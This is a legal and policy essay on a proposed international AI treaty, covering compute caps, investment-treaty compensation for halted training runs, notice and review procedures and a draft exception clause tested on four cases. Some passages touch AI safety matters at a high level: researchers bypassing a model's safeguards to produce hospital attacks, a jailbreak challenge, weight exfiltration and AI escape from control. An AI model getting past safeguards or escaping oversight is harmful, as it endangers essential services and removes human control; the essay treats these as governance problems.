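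The better course is to exempt research on safer training methods below the cap. Researchers should have to show the treaty body any result that would sharply reduce the compute a capable model needs before publishing it. The treaty should not allow safety runs above the cap at first. The parties could later allow one or two a year, once the treaty's testers had shown on smaller models that they could predict what the next size up would be able to do.

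## Taking or closing an AI business for a public purpose

A government that enforces a compute cap may have to stop a company's training run or close its data centre. If the company is foreign, it may be able to claim compensation under an investment treaty. States have concluded more than 2,500 of these treaties, including the investment chapters of trade agreements, and the treaties generally let an investor take its claim directly to arbitration. An AI treaty that required closures but did not address such claims could leave the governments that complied owing large sums in compensation.

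Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi (2026), in *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*, find that technology companies have brought relatively few claims so far, but expect more. Two of the three practise at a law firm, so they have some interest in that forecast. They think a data centre could count as a protected investment. A developer that only serves users over the internet and owns nothing in the country would have more trouble showing that it had invested there.

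### Four conditions for a lawful taking

Investment treaties allow a state to expropriate foreign property on certain conditions. Riffel (2022), in *Indirect Expropriation and the Protection of Public Interests*, lists four, and a state has to meet all of them:

1. It takes the property for a public purpose.
2. It does not discriminate.
3. It follows due process of law.
4. It pays compensation, normally the market value just before the taking.

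A public purpose makes a taking lawful, but the government must still compensate the owner. Under trade law, by contrast, a government that proves it needed an import ban to protect health owes the exporters nothing. In 1978 Costa Rica took a large coastal property for a nature reserve, and in 2000 the *Santa Elena* tribunal ordered it to pay the owners $16 million. The tribunal held that the environmental purpose did not reduce the compensation owed, even if international law required the state to protect the environment. By the same reasoning, a state that took over a laboratory because an AI treaty required it would still owe the owner the laboratory's value.

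Tribunals seldom reject a state's purpose. The best-known exception is *ADC v. Hungary* (2006). Two Cypriot companies had renovated one terminal at Budapest airport and built another, and they ran both until a government decree ended their role at the start of 2002. Hungary said it was aligning its law with the European Union's and protecting the state's strategic interests. The tribunal found that Hungary had not shown which EU rule required the takeover or what the strategic interest was, and held that a state can't create a public interest just by mentioning one. Hungary had also sold most of the airport's operating company to a British firm by the time of the award. It failed the other three conditions too and had to pay about $76 million.

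The *ADC* tribunal valued the investment as of the date of its award instead of the date of the taking, because the taking was unlawful and the airport had since become more valuable. Under this approach, if an AI company was worth $1 billion when a government took it over and $4 billion when a tribunal ruled five years later (both figures are invented), a lawful taking would cost the government $1 billion plus interest and an unlawful one might cost $4 billion.

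### When regulation becomes a taking

Most governments that halt AI work won't seize anything, so the owner would have to claim indirect expropriation, in which it keeps legal title but loses nearly all the use or value of its investment. The government could respond with the police powers doctrine, under which good-faith, non-discriminatory regulation for public welfare is not an expropriation. If that defense succeeds, the government owes no compensation for expropriation.

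*Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016) is the leading example. Uruguay required health warnings to cover 80% of the front and back of cigarette packs, and allowed only one variant of each brand because smokers wrongly believed that "light" versions were safer. Philip Morris withdrew seven of its 13 variants and brought a claim under Uruguay's treaty with Switzerland. The tribunal found no taking because the business had kept enough of its value. It added that the rules were a valid use of police powers. The treaty did not mention these powers, but the tribunal applied the doctrine as part of customary international law.

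Uruguay had not studied every rule itself, but the tribunal said that a country with limited resources could rely on the World Health Organization's tobacco convention and the evidence behind it. One arbitrator disagreed about the single-variant rule, which hardly any other country had tried. An AI treaty could help governments in the same way, since a state that stopped a training run above an agreed cap could cite the treaty as evidence that the limit was reasonable.

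Newer treaties include the police powers doctrine in an annex. A typical one provides that non-discriminatory actions "designed and applied to protect legitimate public welfare objectives" are not indirect expropriations. The main differences are in the escape clauses:

- The EU–Canada agreement (CETA) makes the state pay if the impact is so severe, given the purpose, that it appears "manifestly excessive".
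- The CPTPP and the USMCA make an exception for "rare circumstances" and do not define them.
- RCEP has no escape clause, so it protects regulators best.

Riffel argues that "non-discriminatory" here means a measure applies generally and does not single out one investor. He reads "designed to protect" as requiring only that, when the government adopted the measure, it could contribute to its aim. This requirement is easier to meet than trade law's necessity test.

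Legal scholars disagree about whether a government must compensate investors when it raises its standards after they have invested. Riffel thinks it need not, except in rare circumstances. Khachvani, whose work Riffel discusses, thinks that investors accept the balance between business and public welfare that exists when they invest, and that a state must pay if it shifts that balance far enough to ruin them. The disagreement matters a great deal for frontier AI because most data centres were built before any cap existed. Riffel's view fits the annexes better. It is also reasonable to expect a company that builds frontier models and publicly warns about their dangers to foresee regulation.

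Khachvani's side has a good point about abuse. The tribunal in *Pope & Talbot* warned that a blanket exception for regulation would leave "a gaping loophole" in the protection against expropriation. A state can also lose its defence if it specifically promised the investor not to regulate in that way. The tribunal in *Methanex* made this exception, though it otherwise took a wide view of police powers.

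### A halted run, a closed data centre and copied weights

Investment tribunals do not appear to have ruled on frontier AI either, so the results below are inferences from awards about other industries.

**Halting a training run.** At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, running the 32,000 chips needed to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP cap in three months would cost about $207 million (32,000 × 2,160 hours × $3). If a government stopped the run on its last day, a company whose local investment was worth $2 billion would lose about a tenth of it in wasted computing. The company would keep the chips and could use them for other work. Tribunals have required far greater losses before finding expropriation. One treated the loss of two-thirds of an investment's value as substantial, according to Riffel, and others required a total loss.

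The company would have a better claim under the separate duty of fair and equitable treatment, which many tribunals read as protecting investors from arbitrary decisions and broken assurances. A government that approved the run and then stopped it without new evidence would have a weak defense, though a much stronger one if the permit had said inspectors could order a pause at any time.

Suppose a $2 billion data centre consists of chips worth $1.2 billion and a site worth $800 million. If a government orders it to close, the owner can sell the chips for $900 million and the site for $200 million, losing 45% of the investment. But if the AI treaty also prevents the owner from selling the chips, it recovers only $200 million and loses 90%. Two measures that would each fall short of expropriation could therefore amount to expropriation when combined.

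The outcome would then depend on the police powers doctrine. A government would have a good defence if it closed every large site whose owner refused inspection, even if only one owner refused. It would not have a good defence if it closed a foreign site but left a similar domestic one open. It would also struggle to defend closing a site and then running the chips itself, because that looks like an ordinary seizure.

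A developer that has to give a public body a copy of its model's weights keeps its own copy, so it can still run the model and sell access. If a testing institute received the weights, kept them secret and deleted them afterwards, the developer would lose very little. If a ministry ran the model for its own staff, the developer would lose at least a customer. Giving the weights to domestic competitors could destroy most of the weights' commercial value, which depends on others not having them.

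A treaty should treat the first of these transfers as inspection and the other two as takings that require payment. Some investment treaties also forbid governments from demanding technology as a condition of investing, and that ban would apply no matter how little value the developer lost. If the weights are stored abroad, however, a tribunal might find that they were never an investment in the country that demanded them.

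### One cancelled contract and two awards

AI facilities often serve both civilian and military users, so a government that takes one over may give several reasons. Two tribunals treated such a mix of reasons differently in disputes over the same Indian satellite contract.

In 2005 an Indian company, Devas, agreed to lease satellite capacity from the commercial arm of India's space agency to offer mobile internet and video across the country. In February 2011 a cabinet committee took back the radio frequencies, citing the needs of the armed forces, railways, public utilities and society. Shareholders based in Mauritius brought a claim under India's treaty with that country, and Deutsche Telekom, which owned about a fifth of Devas, brought one under India's treaty with Germany. The Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) in The Hague administered both cases and has published the *Award on Jurisdiction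 and Merits* (2016) in the first and the *Interim Award* (2017) in the second.

| | Mauritian shareholders | Deutsche Telekom |
|---|---|---|
| Security exception in the treaty | Covers action "directed to the protection of" essential security interests | Covers restrictions "to the extent necessary for" that protection |
| How the tribunal dealt with mixed reasons | It divided the frequencies between security and other purposes | It asked whether the decision mainly targeted security and was objectively required |
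| Finding on security | The exception covers 60% | The exception does not apply |
| Result | India owes compensation for expropriating the other 40% | The treaty protects the whole investment |

The first tribunal held that a state which properly invokes the security exception owes no compensation from then on, even for a permanent taking. The exception doesn't excuse earlier breaches. For the remaining 40%, the tribunal accepted that India had a public purpose and had not discriminated, but found that it had not met the requirements for due process and compensation. Officials had met the investors more than a dozen times without telling them about the internal review. The tribunal also found that India had breached its duty of fair and equitable treatment, according to IISD's *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach* (2018).

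The majority reached the 60% figure by judgment rather than calculation. The armed forces had asked for 17.5 megahertz (MHz) of spectrum by 2012, another 40 MHz by 2017 and another 50 MHz by 2022. These requests totalled 107.5 MHz, more than the 70 MHz leased to Devas. The majority doubted that the armed forces would get it all, because governments rarely grant military requests in full and the cabinet committee had not allocated any of the spectrum. The majority decided that a reasonable share for security "would not exceed 60%".

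The tribunal in Deutsche Telekom's case saw less heavily redacted documents and found several other motives. Newspapers had suggested that Devas got its spectrum too cheaply, and officials feared a scandal and considered the contract's penalties for late satellites too harsh. After India decided to cancel the contract, departments argued for almost four years about what to do with the frequencies, and the telecommunications department kept 40 MHz of the same band to auction commercially. The tribunal concluded that India had not shown that cancelling the contract was necessary for its security, and held India liable for unfair treatment.

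The different treaty wording explains part of the disagreement, as the 2017 PCA award points out. But the second tribunal also agreed with the dissenting arbitrator in the first case, who argued that a decision that left the use of the frequencies open could not have been directed at security. This view is more convincing, because the majority in the first case had to guess how much spectrum the army would eventually receive and so had little basis for saying what the government took it for.

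Dividing a measure between its purposes stops a government from avoiding all compensation by adding the word "defence" to an economic policy, and it doesn't punish a government with a real security need for mentioning another purpose. This could work for a data centre if a ministry reserved a fixed share of the chips, but it would not work for model weights, because the same copy can serve both an army and a university. An AI treaty should therefore require a state that takes AI assets for security to specify at the time how it will use them, and to pay for any other use.

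### An environmental exception without free regulation

*Eco Oro v. Colombia* raised the question of compensation in an environmental dispute. A Canadian company held a concession to mine gold in the Santurbán páramo, a high mountain wetland that supplies water to nearby cities. Colombia banned mining in such areas, and in 2016 its Constitutional Court struck down an exemption for existing concessions. The company lost about half its concession area and brought a claim under the Canada-Colombia trade agreement.

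In 2021 the tribunal found that the ban was a legitimate use of police powers and not an indirect expropriation. But a majority held that Colombia had breached the minimum standard of treatment, a basic guarantee of fairness, by handling the wetland's boundaries inconsistently.

The agreement had an exception allowing measures necessary to protect life or health. The tribunal ruled that this exception let Colombia adopt the ban but did not free it from paying compensation for the breach. Canada, the home government of the investor, Eco Oro, had told the tribunal that a measure covered by the exception creates no liability. In 2024 the tribunal awarded no damages because Eco Oro had not proved its loss, but other investors can still cite the tribunal's interpretation of the exception.

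Riffel considers the ruling wrong because a state normally owes compensation for breaking international law, and a state covered by a valid exception has not broken it. The tribunal had compared the exception with the annex on expropriation, which does state when a measure is not an expropriation, and inferred that the exception must have a weaker effect. He replies that the two provisions serve different purposes, since the annex defines what counts as a taking and the exception justifies conduct that would otherwise breach the agreement.

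To avoid the difficulty, Henckels (2018), in *Should Investment Treaties Contain Public Policy Exceptions?*, recommends starting from the reading that an exception is a permission rather than a defence. If it is a permission, the duty never applied to the measure, so the state has nothing to compensate. If it is a defence, the state admits that it did not observe the duty and then justifies itself, so an investor can argue that the state should still pay. The question was becoming more practical when she wrote, because 43% of the investment agreements signed between 2011 and 2016 contained exceptions, compared with 7% of earlier ones.

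Even Riffel believes that when a general exception covers a measure that really is an expropriation, the state should still pay the market value, because payment is one of the conditions for a lawful taking. The first Indian tribunal reached the opposite result for a security exception. Because tribunals and scholars disagree, the drafters of an AI treaty can't rely on the word "exception" to settle whether a government has to pay.

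### Who should bear the cost

The first argument for compensating investors is fairness. If closing one company makes everyone safer, it seems wrong for that company to bear the whole cost. The *Santa Elena* reasoning supports this view. Compensation also gives governments a reason to compare a closure's benefits with its costs, and less incentive to use safety as an excuse for taking a foreign competitor's assets. A developer that expects payment may also have less reason to hide a dangerous result from inspectors.

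The argument against is that the prospect of a claim deters governments from regulating. In 2013 New Zealand said it would wait for the outcome of legal challenges to Australia's plain cigarette packs, including a claim by Philip Morris, before introducing its own. This is good evidence of delay, although a trade dispute over the same law contributed to it. Riffel thinks that broad readings of fair and equitable treatment cause most of this deterrence, because an investor must suffer a very large loss to claim expropriation. An AI treaty that dealt only with expropriation would not address the bigger source of claims.

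Compensation can also encourage the conduct that a treaty is meant to prevent, because the public in effect insures the developer against its own model being dangerous. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion, would earn $1.6 billion if completed, and has a 50% chance of being so dangerous that regulators stop it just before the end. Without compensation, the developer can expect to receive 0.5 × 1.6, or $0.8 billion, which is less than the run costs, so it does not start. If the government refunds the cost of a halted run, the expected amount rises to 0.8 + 0.5 × 1, or $1.3 billion, and starting becomes profitable.

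A country that closes an AI site may receive only a small part of the benefit. In an invented example, if closing a site would avoid $10 billion in expected harm worldwide, and 2% of that harm would fall on the host country, the host would gain $200 million. It would be worse off overall if it had to pay the owner $1 billion. The other parties to the agreement could share the cost, as wealthy countries do for developing ones through the Montreal Protocol's fund.

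Compensation should depend on what the government does with the asset. The government should pay market value when it acquires weights, chips or a data centre for its own use, except for copies made only for inspection. It should pay nothing for stopping work that the treaty already prohibits. If a developer kept to its permit and the government later changed its mind, reimbursing the developer's reasonable costs seems fair. Compensating it for lost profits does not, because that would reward the developer for betting that a risky model would be allowed.

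### Which treaty prevails

A clear rule on compensation would not help much if investors could avoid it by suing under an older investment treaty. The Vienna Convention favors the later of two treaties on the same subject, but a tribunal could decide that AI safety and investment protection are different subjects. When European governments argued that EU law overrode the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investors, investment tribunals mostly found that the two covered different subjects.

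*S.D. Myers v. Canada* (2000) shows that a separate safety treaty may give a state little protection from an investor's claim. Canada had temporarily banned exports of toxic PCB waste, which an American company wanted to process in Ohio. Canada cited the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which the United States had not ratified. The tribunal found that Canada had mainly wanted to protect its own waste industry. It held that even under a binding environmental treaty, Canada would have had to choose an equally effective measure that did less harm to trade. Canada had to pay about C$6 million.

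The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), under which that claim arose, contained a priority clause. Article 104 gave precedence to specific trade obligations in several environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, provided that a state with equally effective ways to comply chose the one least inconsistent with NAFTA. An AI treaty could include a similar clause giving precedence to the measures it requires. The condition on choosing between alternatives would also discourage a government from closing a data centre when disconnecting some chips would be enough.

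The investment chapter of the Australia–Singapore trade agreement offers a still simpler model. Henckels reports that under it "[n]o claim may be brought" over a tobacco control measure. The same words could protect measures that an AI treaty requires its members to take, such as halting a training run above the treaty's cap. They should not protect everything that a government labels AI safety, because a government could then seize a competitor's laboratory without paying compensation.

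The treaty would have to amend its members' existing investment treaties with one another so that tribunals applied these rules. States did something similar for tax in a 2016 convention that modifies many bilateral tax treaties at once. But investors from a non-member would keep their rights, as with the source-code clauses. In Devas, the tribunal heard the claim under the Mauritian treaty even though one of the Mauritian shareholders was affiliated with an American venture capital firm. A developer could likewise own its data centre through a company in a country that had not joined the AI treaty.

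Some investment treaties let a state deny protection to a company that has no real business in its supposed home country and whose owners are from elsewhere. Members of an AI treaty should insist on that right when they renegotiate investment treaties with non-members. It would not stop claims from companies that really are based in non-member states, so members would still need to set aside money for some closures or persuade those states to join the AI treaty.

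## Notice, review and expiry, with a draft clause tested on four cases

A government can meet every other condition of an exception and still leave its treaty partners in the dark if it doesn't have to tell them what it has done. Health law offers the closest working model of a procedure. The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) administers and nearly every country has accepted, allow a state to go beyond WHO's advice during an outbreak, for instance by closing its border to travellers. Article 43 attaches these steps:

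1. The state bases its decision on scientific principles and the available evidence. Where the evidence is insufficient, it uses whatever information it has.
2. If the measure keeps travellers or goods out, or delays them for more than 24 hours, the state informs WHO within 48 hours of applying it and explains the health reasons, unless WHO had already recommended the measure.
3. WHO shares this information with other states and may ask the government to reconsider.
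4. The state reviews the measure within three months, taking WHO's advice into account.
5. Any state that the measure affects may ask for consultations.

Amendments that took effect for most countries in September 2025 let WHO's Director-General help with those consultations and keep what the two sides say confidential. The original text, *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), provided for neither. Negotiators also received proposals to reduce states' discretion under Article 43, but the final amendments left them out.

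### How well states followed the health rules

In August 2014, WHO declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa an international emergency and advised against general travel bans. *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2016) used mainly official websites to check what governments did. Of the 187 countries with usable data, 58 (31%) imposed substantial restrictions, including 43 that barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola.

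Some of these measures made little medical sense. Afghanistan required a certificate that a traveller was free of Ebola, although symptoms can take 21 days to appear and a test may miss the virus until the third day of symptoms. Iraq exempted holders of diplomatic passports from a similar requirement.

Going beyond WHO's advice does not in itself breach Article 43, which allows stricter measures if no milder one would give the same protection. But some governments avoided the procedure altogether. When WHO asked them to justify their Ebola measures, they replied that the measures were not "health-related", so the regulations did not apply. *The Stellenbosch Consensus on Legal National Responses to Public Health Risks* (Habibi, Hoffman and colleagues, 2020) reports this reply and considers it wrong. A government could similarly ban a foreign AI model and call the ban industrial policy, so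 the duty to notify should depend on what a measure does.

The COVID-19 pandemic put the rules under more strain. *The adoption of international travel measures during the first year* finds that 60% of WHO's members had adopted some travel measure by the time WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020. The most common early measure was health screening, which usually doesn't delay anyone for long, so that figure overstates the defiance. Oman's suspension of flights to China is a clearer case. *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response* (Eaton and Humphreys, 2020) reports that Oman's head of disease surveillance told a government committee on 3 February that WHO advised against travel restrictions, then learned half an hour after leaving the meeting that the flights would stop.

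Scholars disagree about how much the rules were to blame. *Managing borders during public health emergencies of international concern* describes the criteria in Article 43 as "somewhat malleable", partly because the evidence was thin and kept changing. *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* accuses governments of imposing discriminatory bans without giving public health reasons.

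These figures show that many governments will act first and explain later, if at all, when they are frightened and face no consequences for silence. The figures do not show how many missed the 48-hour deadline. The regulations contain no penalty, and arbitration is compulsory only for states that have agreed to it in advance. WHO relies on peer pressure and publicity, which Rhymer and Speare regard as a weakness.

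An AI treaty could deny the exception to a state that gives no notice. A milder rule would count silence as evidence against the state. The International Court of Justice did this in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, holding that a state's failure to report an act of self-defence to the UN Security Council may suggest that the state did not believe it was acting in self-defence. The stricter rule seems better for AI, since sending a notice takes an official an hour or two. It should allow a late notice to restore the exception from that day on, because otherwise a government that missed the deadline would have no reason to report.

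### When to give notice, and what to put in it

A state that blocks a model can reasonably act first and give notice within 48 hours. A training run above the compute cap is harder to undo, so a state should give notice before starting one.

If the treaty requires 30 days' notice before a run *passes the cap*, the state can start an urgent run at once. A cluster of 32,000 chips needs about three months to reach the cap, so the review will finish while the run is still lawful. A cluster of 200,000 such chips would reach the cap in about two weeks, and the state would have to pause there for roughly another two.

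The notice should identify the model or run, the danger, the evidence, and the milder measures the government considered. It should also state what would end the measure. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines the similar problem of when a treaty should relax its compute limit, and finds that easily checked conditions tend to be poor measures of danger. It describes a test in which no tester, in 3,000 hours of combined effort, got a protected model to give harmful answers to all ten questions in a set. After the challenge opened to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A government that had promised to lift a ban after 3,000 hours of failed attempts would have lifted it too early, even though its condition was clear.

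### Showing evidence without publishing it

Governments will say that they can't explain themselves without revealing secrets, and a clause like paragraph (a) of GATT Article XXI would let them stay silent. If an AI treaty instead requires them to show secret evidence to inspectors alone, there are several ways to limit what the inspectors leave with.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on "managed access", a state hosting inspectors at a sensitive site may cover equipment, log off computers and remove confidential papers. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of opening them all. The host must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it kept from them does not breach the convention. These rules were written for short-notice inspections prompted by another state's accusation. No member requested such an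 inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the rules have had little testing in a real dispute.

For an AI measure, inspectors could read the evidence in a secure room, take no copies and publish only their answers to questions that the treaty sets in advance. If researchers have found a way around a model's safeguards, the method is dangerous to publish, so inspectors could try it on the developer's machines and report how often it worked and whether it also worked on comparable models.

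A government can also commit itself to its evidence without revealing it. It runs the file of evidence through a hash function, which converts it into a short string of characters, and publishes the string with its notice. Changing even one word of the file would produce a different string. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the string, and if the government first adds random characters to the file, outsiders can't use the string to check guesses about the contents either. When inspectors later read the file, they compute the string again and compare it with the published one. A match shows that the government hasn't changed its reasons since the notice, but doesn't prove that those reasons were true.

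Intelligence about a rival's secret training run is the hardest kind of evidence to protect. If only six people at a laboratory knew about the run, even saying that the evidence is convincing could expose the informant. A state with such intelligence would do better to request an inspection of the rival's site and let the inspectors find their own proof.

### Review and expiry

Three months is too long to wait for the first review of an AI measure. The American access order of June 2026 lasted 18 days, so a review on the health regulations' three-month timetable would have come more than ten weeks after it ended. Two weeks is enough for technical staff to answer a few narrow questions, such as whether they can reproduce the fault and whether a filter would stop it. If the treaty also required them to decide whether a model might escape human control, they could only guess in that time.

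Every measure should also have an end date, and the parties have to choose what happens if they can't agree by then on whether to renew it. Suppose 15 states decide by a two-thirds majority, so any six can block a decision. Those six could end a measure that lapses unless the states vote to renew it, or keep one that continues unless the states vote to end it.

An exception to the compute cap should lapse by default, because a mistaken extension puts every other country at risk. But ending a restriction on a model too soon could release something dangerous, so the government could renew that restriction itself, provided it answers the reviewers' objections with evidence.

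Expiry dates also change how companies behave. Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to end will spend the waiting time preparing to expand. Likewise, a developer whose model a government has blocked for 90 days might wait instead of fixing the fault. The power to renew the block should discourage this.

### Remedies when a state misuses the exception

Under WTO law, a government that loses a dispute has to bring its measure into line, and if it refuses, the winner may restrict trade in return. The loser does not usually pay for harm already done. With a fast-moving product, this makes abuse profitable. Suppose a government blocks a foreign model for 90 days without good reason and a domestic company gains $300 million in sales. If the only remedy is to lift the block, the country keeps the gain. If there is a 60% chance that reviewers rule against the block, the penalty has to exceed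 $500 million ($300 million ÷ 0.6) for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. A treaty could provide for this by letting the winner suspend trade benefits equivalent to past harm as well as future harm.

A penalty is a poor remedy for a forbidden training run, because the model would still exist. The treaty needs to keep the weights in one place until the review is over. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. An ordinary connection of one gigabit a second could send it elsewhere in about four and a half hours. If inspectors limited the site's outgoing connection to one megabit a second, sending it would take about six months. Compressing the weights would shorten that, and someone could still carry out a disk, so inspectors would also have to be on site. If the review went against the state, the inspectors could watch the state erase the weights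 and have some confidence that no copy had left.

### Withdrawal as the last resort

A state that can't get what it wants from an exception may leave the agreement. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty", have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain those events. Finke's survey of how several treaties with exit clauses have fared wrongly gives the NPT's notice period as six months.

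| Treaty or proposal | Notice | Record |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, reversed it, and announced it again in 2003; many states don't recognise it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Nobody has left |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 1 year | The United States has left twice |
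| Draft treaty against superintelligence | 12 months | Proposal |
| Finke | 4 months | Proposal |

The 12-month period comes from the draft discussed earlier for its medical exemptions. The version on the book's website repeats the "supreme interests" formula, but requires a departing state to spend the year sending abroad or permanently disabling, under supervision, its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even after it leaves, other members may act against it if credible evidence shows that it is working towards superintelligence. A state that wants to leave to train a larger model gains nothing by following this procedure, and would probably break the treaty instead.

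Finke derives his four months from the time it takes to build a data centre. In his scenario, a country outside the treaty that was far behind obtains enough chips for a run at the limit and starts building. The fastest construction planned for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre would take 12 months, but one frontier facility took about four. He therefore concludes that members should be free to respond within four months, which is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 agreements examined in an earlier study.

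The calculation assumes that members notice the construction on the first day. If they notice two months late, they are free two months after the site opens. They still have some time, because the outsider needs to train a model after the building is finished. Finke also points out that construction may get faster, which would require a shorter period.

If every capable country had joined the agreement, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because the exits from the NPT and the missile treaty were so controversial. Under the Vienna Convention, a party generally can't leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies a right to it. A state may also leave after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks the emergence of an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking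 the members might qualify. That seems doubtful, because negotiators who had discussed this scenario could hardly call it unforeseen.

### Whether an exception keeps states in

A workable exception lets a frightened government respond faster than it could by withdrawing from the agreement. In Finke's scenario, a member that withdrew would have to wait four months, and its departure would end inspections of its own sites. With an exception that covered an outsider's training run, it could respond after a 30-day review and the inspectors would stay. If the review took six months, withdrawal would be faster, and a government in a hurry would choose it.

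Past withdrawals give some reason to doubt this, however. The Paris Agreement lets each country set its own emissions target, which is about as flexible as a treaty can be, and the United States still left twice. It left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it wanted lasting freedom to build defences, not relief during an emergency. North Korea wanted nuclear weapons, and no exception could have allowed them without defeating the NPT's purpose.

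A state that has come to rely on an exception can also leave the treaty after losing a dispute over it. Japan left the whaling convention in 2019, five years after it lost the case over its research permits. Other disputes contributed to its departure, so this is only weak evidence. An exception is most likely to keep a government in the treaty if that government wants the treaty to work but fears a particular event, and it will do little to keep one that has decided the treaty was a mistake.

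Having to give notice may deter some governments from using an exception. Russia announced in 2023 that it was suspending its part in New START, the last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, without formally withdrawing. A state that would rather not explain itself can do the same under an AI treaty, and a generous exception won't change its mind if using the exception means showing inspectors its evidence.

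### A draft clause

The wording below is invented for illustration. It assumes a treaty with a compute cap, inspections, obligations on trade and access, and a technical body that employs the inspectors.

1. **Purposes.** Despite its duties on trade, access and source code, a party may restrict a frontier model or the chips used to train one, or demand access to a model for testing. It may do so where this is necessary to prevent help with weapons capable of mass casualties, attacks on essential services, or the loss of human control over AI systems.
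2. **Compute cap.** A party may exceed the cap where this is necessary to defend itself against an armed attack, a continuing attack by AI systems on its essential services, or a training run above the cap by another state. The technical body must first find that the situation exists.
3. **Link to the measure.** A measure is necessary if it is likely to make a material contribution to its purpose, and no reasonably available alternative would do as well with less harm to trade and access or, for a run above the cap, with less danger to other states. If the evidence is insufficient, a party may act provisionally under part 1 while it seeks more.
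4. **Non-discrimination.** A party shall treat like models, developers and users alike, base any difference on risk, and accept safeguards comparable in effectiveness to its own. In an emergency it has seven days, once for each model, to meet this requirement.
5. **Procedure.** A party shall notify the technical body within 48 hours of a measure under part 1, and at least 30 days before a run passes the cap under part 2. It shall give its reasons within a week and show any secret evidence to inspectors. The technical body shall publish its conclusions within 14 days of the measure, or within 30 days of notice of a run. Until then, the weights from the run shall stay at a monitored site. A party can't rely on this article for any period before it gives notice.
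6. **Expiry.** Every measure ends after 90 days. A party may renew a measure under part 1 if it answers the technical body's conclusions with evidence. Renewal under part 2 requires the agreement of two-thirds of the parties.
7. **Compensation.** A party shall pay market value for anything it takes for its own use, and reasonable costs if it stops work that complied with its permit. It owes nothing for stopping work that this treaty prohibits. Investors may not claim more under any other agreement between the parties.
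8. **Duties without exception.** Nothing in this article permits a party to refuse inspectors, leave weights unprotected, or conceal an AI system's escape from control.

Governments would disagree most about the last sentence of part 2. The United States has refused outside review of its security decisions in trade disputes, and would probably prefer this alternative: "The party shall decide in good faith whether the situation exists, and shall explain its decision to the inspectors." With that wording, the technical body could criticise a run but not prevent it. More states might sign, but the clause would have the weakness of any self-judging exception. The alternative is tolerable only because part 8 keeps inspectors on site.

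Part 8 has a precedent in human rights law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state suspend some rights in a public emergency if it immediately tells the other parties which ones and why. No state may suspend the bans on torture and slavery.

Part 7 refers to other agreements because of the *Eco Oro* case. OECD's *The future of Investment treaties* (2021) recounts that the tribunal held compensation could still be owed when a general exception applied, although both governments party to the treaty had argued otherwise. The same note cites a study which found that governments often fail to raise their exceptions properly when investors sue. A notice under part 5 would help with that too, because the government would already have stated its reasons on the record.

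### Four cases

**Access cut after a bypass.** Researchers get past the safeguards of a popular model and make it write working attacks on hospital software. The model's home government bans all foreign use the same evening but lets domestic users keep access. The government notifies the technical body the next day.

Protecting hospitals is a qualifying purpose because they are an essential service. Part 4 allows for an emergency, so the order is lawful for a week even though it divides users by nationality. After that it is unlawful, because a domestic criminal could use the bypass just as well. The government could instead cut off everyone, have the developer disable the model's coding functions, or admit only users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

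The clause's weak point is deciding when the danger has passed. The developer will probably patch the model within days and report that its testers can't repeat the attack, but the public may soon find another attack that works. Reviewers would have to decide how much testing is enough, because the clause doesn't specify an amount.

**A demand for foreign weights.** A country that buys AI services wants to check whether a foreign model would help someone make a pathogen. Its regulator asks for the weights, which allow a more thorough test than the developer's interface. The developer declines, and its home government supports it, saying that sending the weights abroad would make them easier to steal.

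Part 1 allows the buyer to demand access as a condition of sale, and part 3 requires the buyer to use the least harmful method that works. Testing on secured machines in the developer's country would be enough, so the regulator can demand the test but not a copy of the model. The home government can't block such a test by citing the risk of theft, because the weights never leave the country. If the developer still refuses, the buyer may keep the model off its market.

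It is harder to show that the tested weights are the ones customers use. Inspectors could send the same questions to the tested model and the deployed one, with random variation switched off, and compare the answers. This would catch a careless substitution, but it would not rule out that the developer had kept a second version for certain customers or switched versions after the test.

**A military laboratory above the cap.** A defence ministry starts a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the cap, on 100,000 chips at a closed base. The run will take about 87 days and pass the cap after 29. The ministry gives no notice. Inspectors trace the run to the base through satellite images and electricity records, but the ministry refuses them entry and says that a rival is also secretly exceeding the cap.

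The run is unlawful under both versions of part 2. The ministry gave no notice, and it also breached part 8 by refusing inspectors. If it feared its rival, it could have asked for an inspection of the rival's site before starting, and a confirmed breach there would have justified its own run.

This case is legally the easiest of the four, but its practical answer is the least satisfactory because the clause cannot stop the chips from running. Other parties can suspend trade and model access, but if they respond by suspending the cap for themselves, there will be more dangerous runs. The outcome depends on whether inspectors find the base in the first month and whether the other states are willing to bear the economic cost of sanctions.

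**A ban on a foreign open-weight model.** A government bans a foreign model that anyone can download, saying that criminals could remove its safeguards and use it to attack power grids. The government does not restrict a domestic company that sells an equally capable model, which also has downloadable weights and safeguards that are just as easy to remove.

The ban fails part 4 because the government has to restrict both models or neither, unless it can show a difference in risk. The ban would also be hard to justify under part 3. Thousands of people may already have copies of the foreign model, and criminals who lose access to it can use the domestic one, so the ban contributes very little to its purpose.

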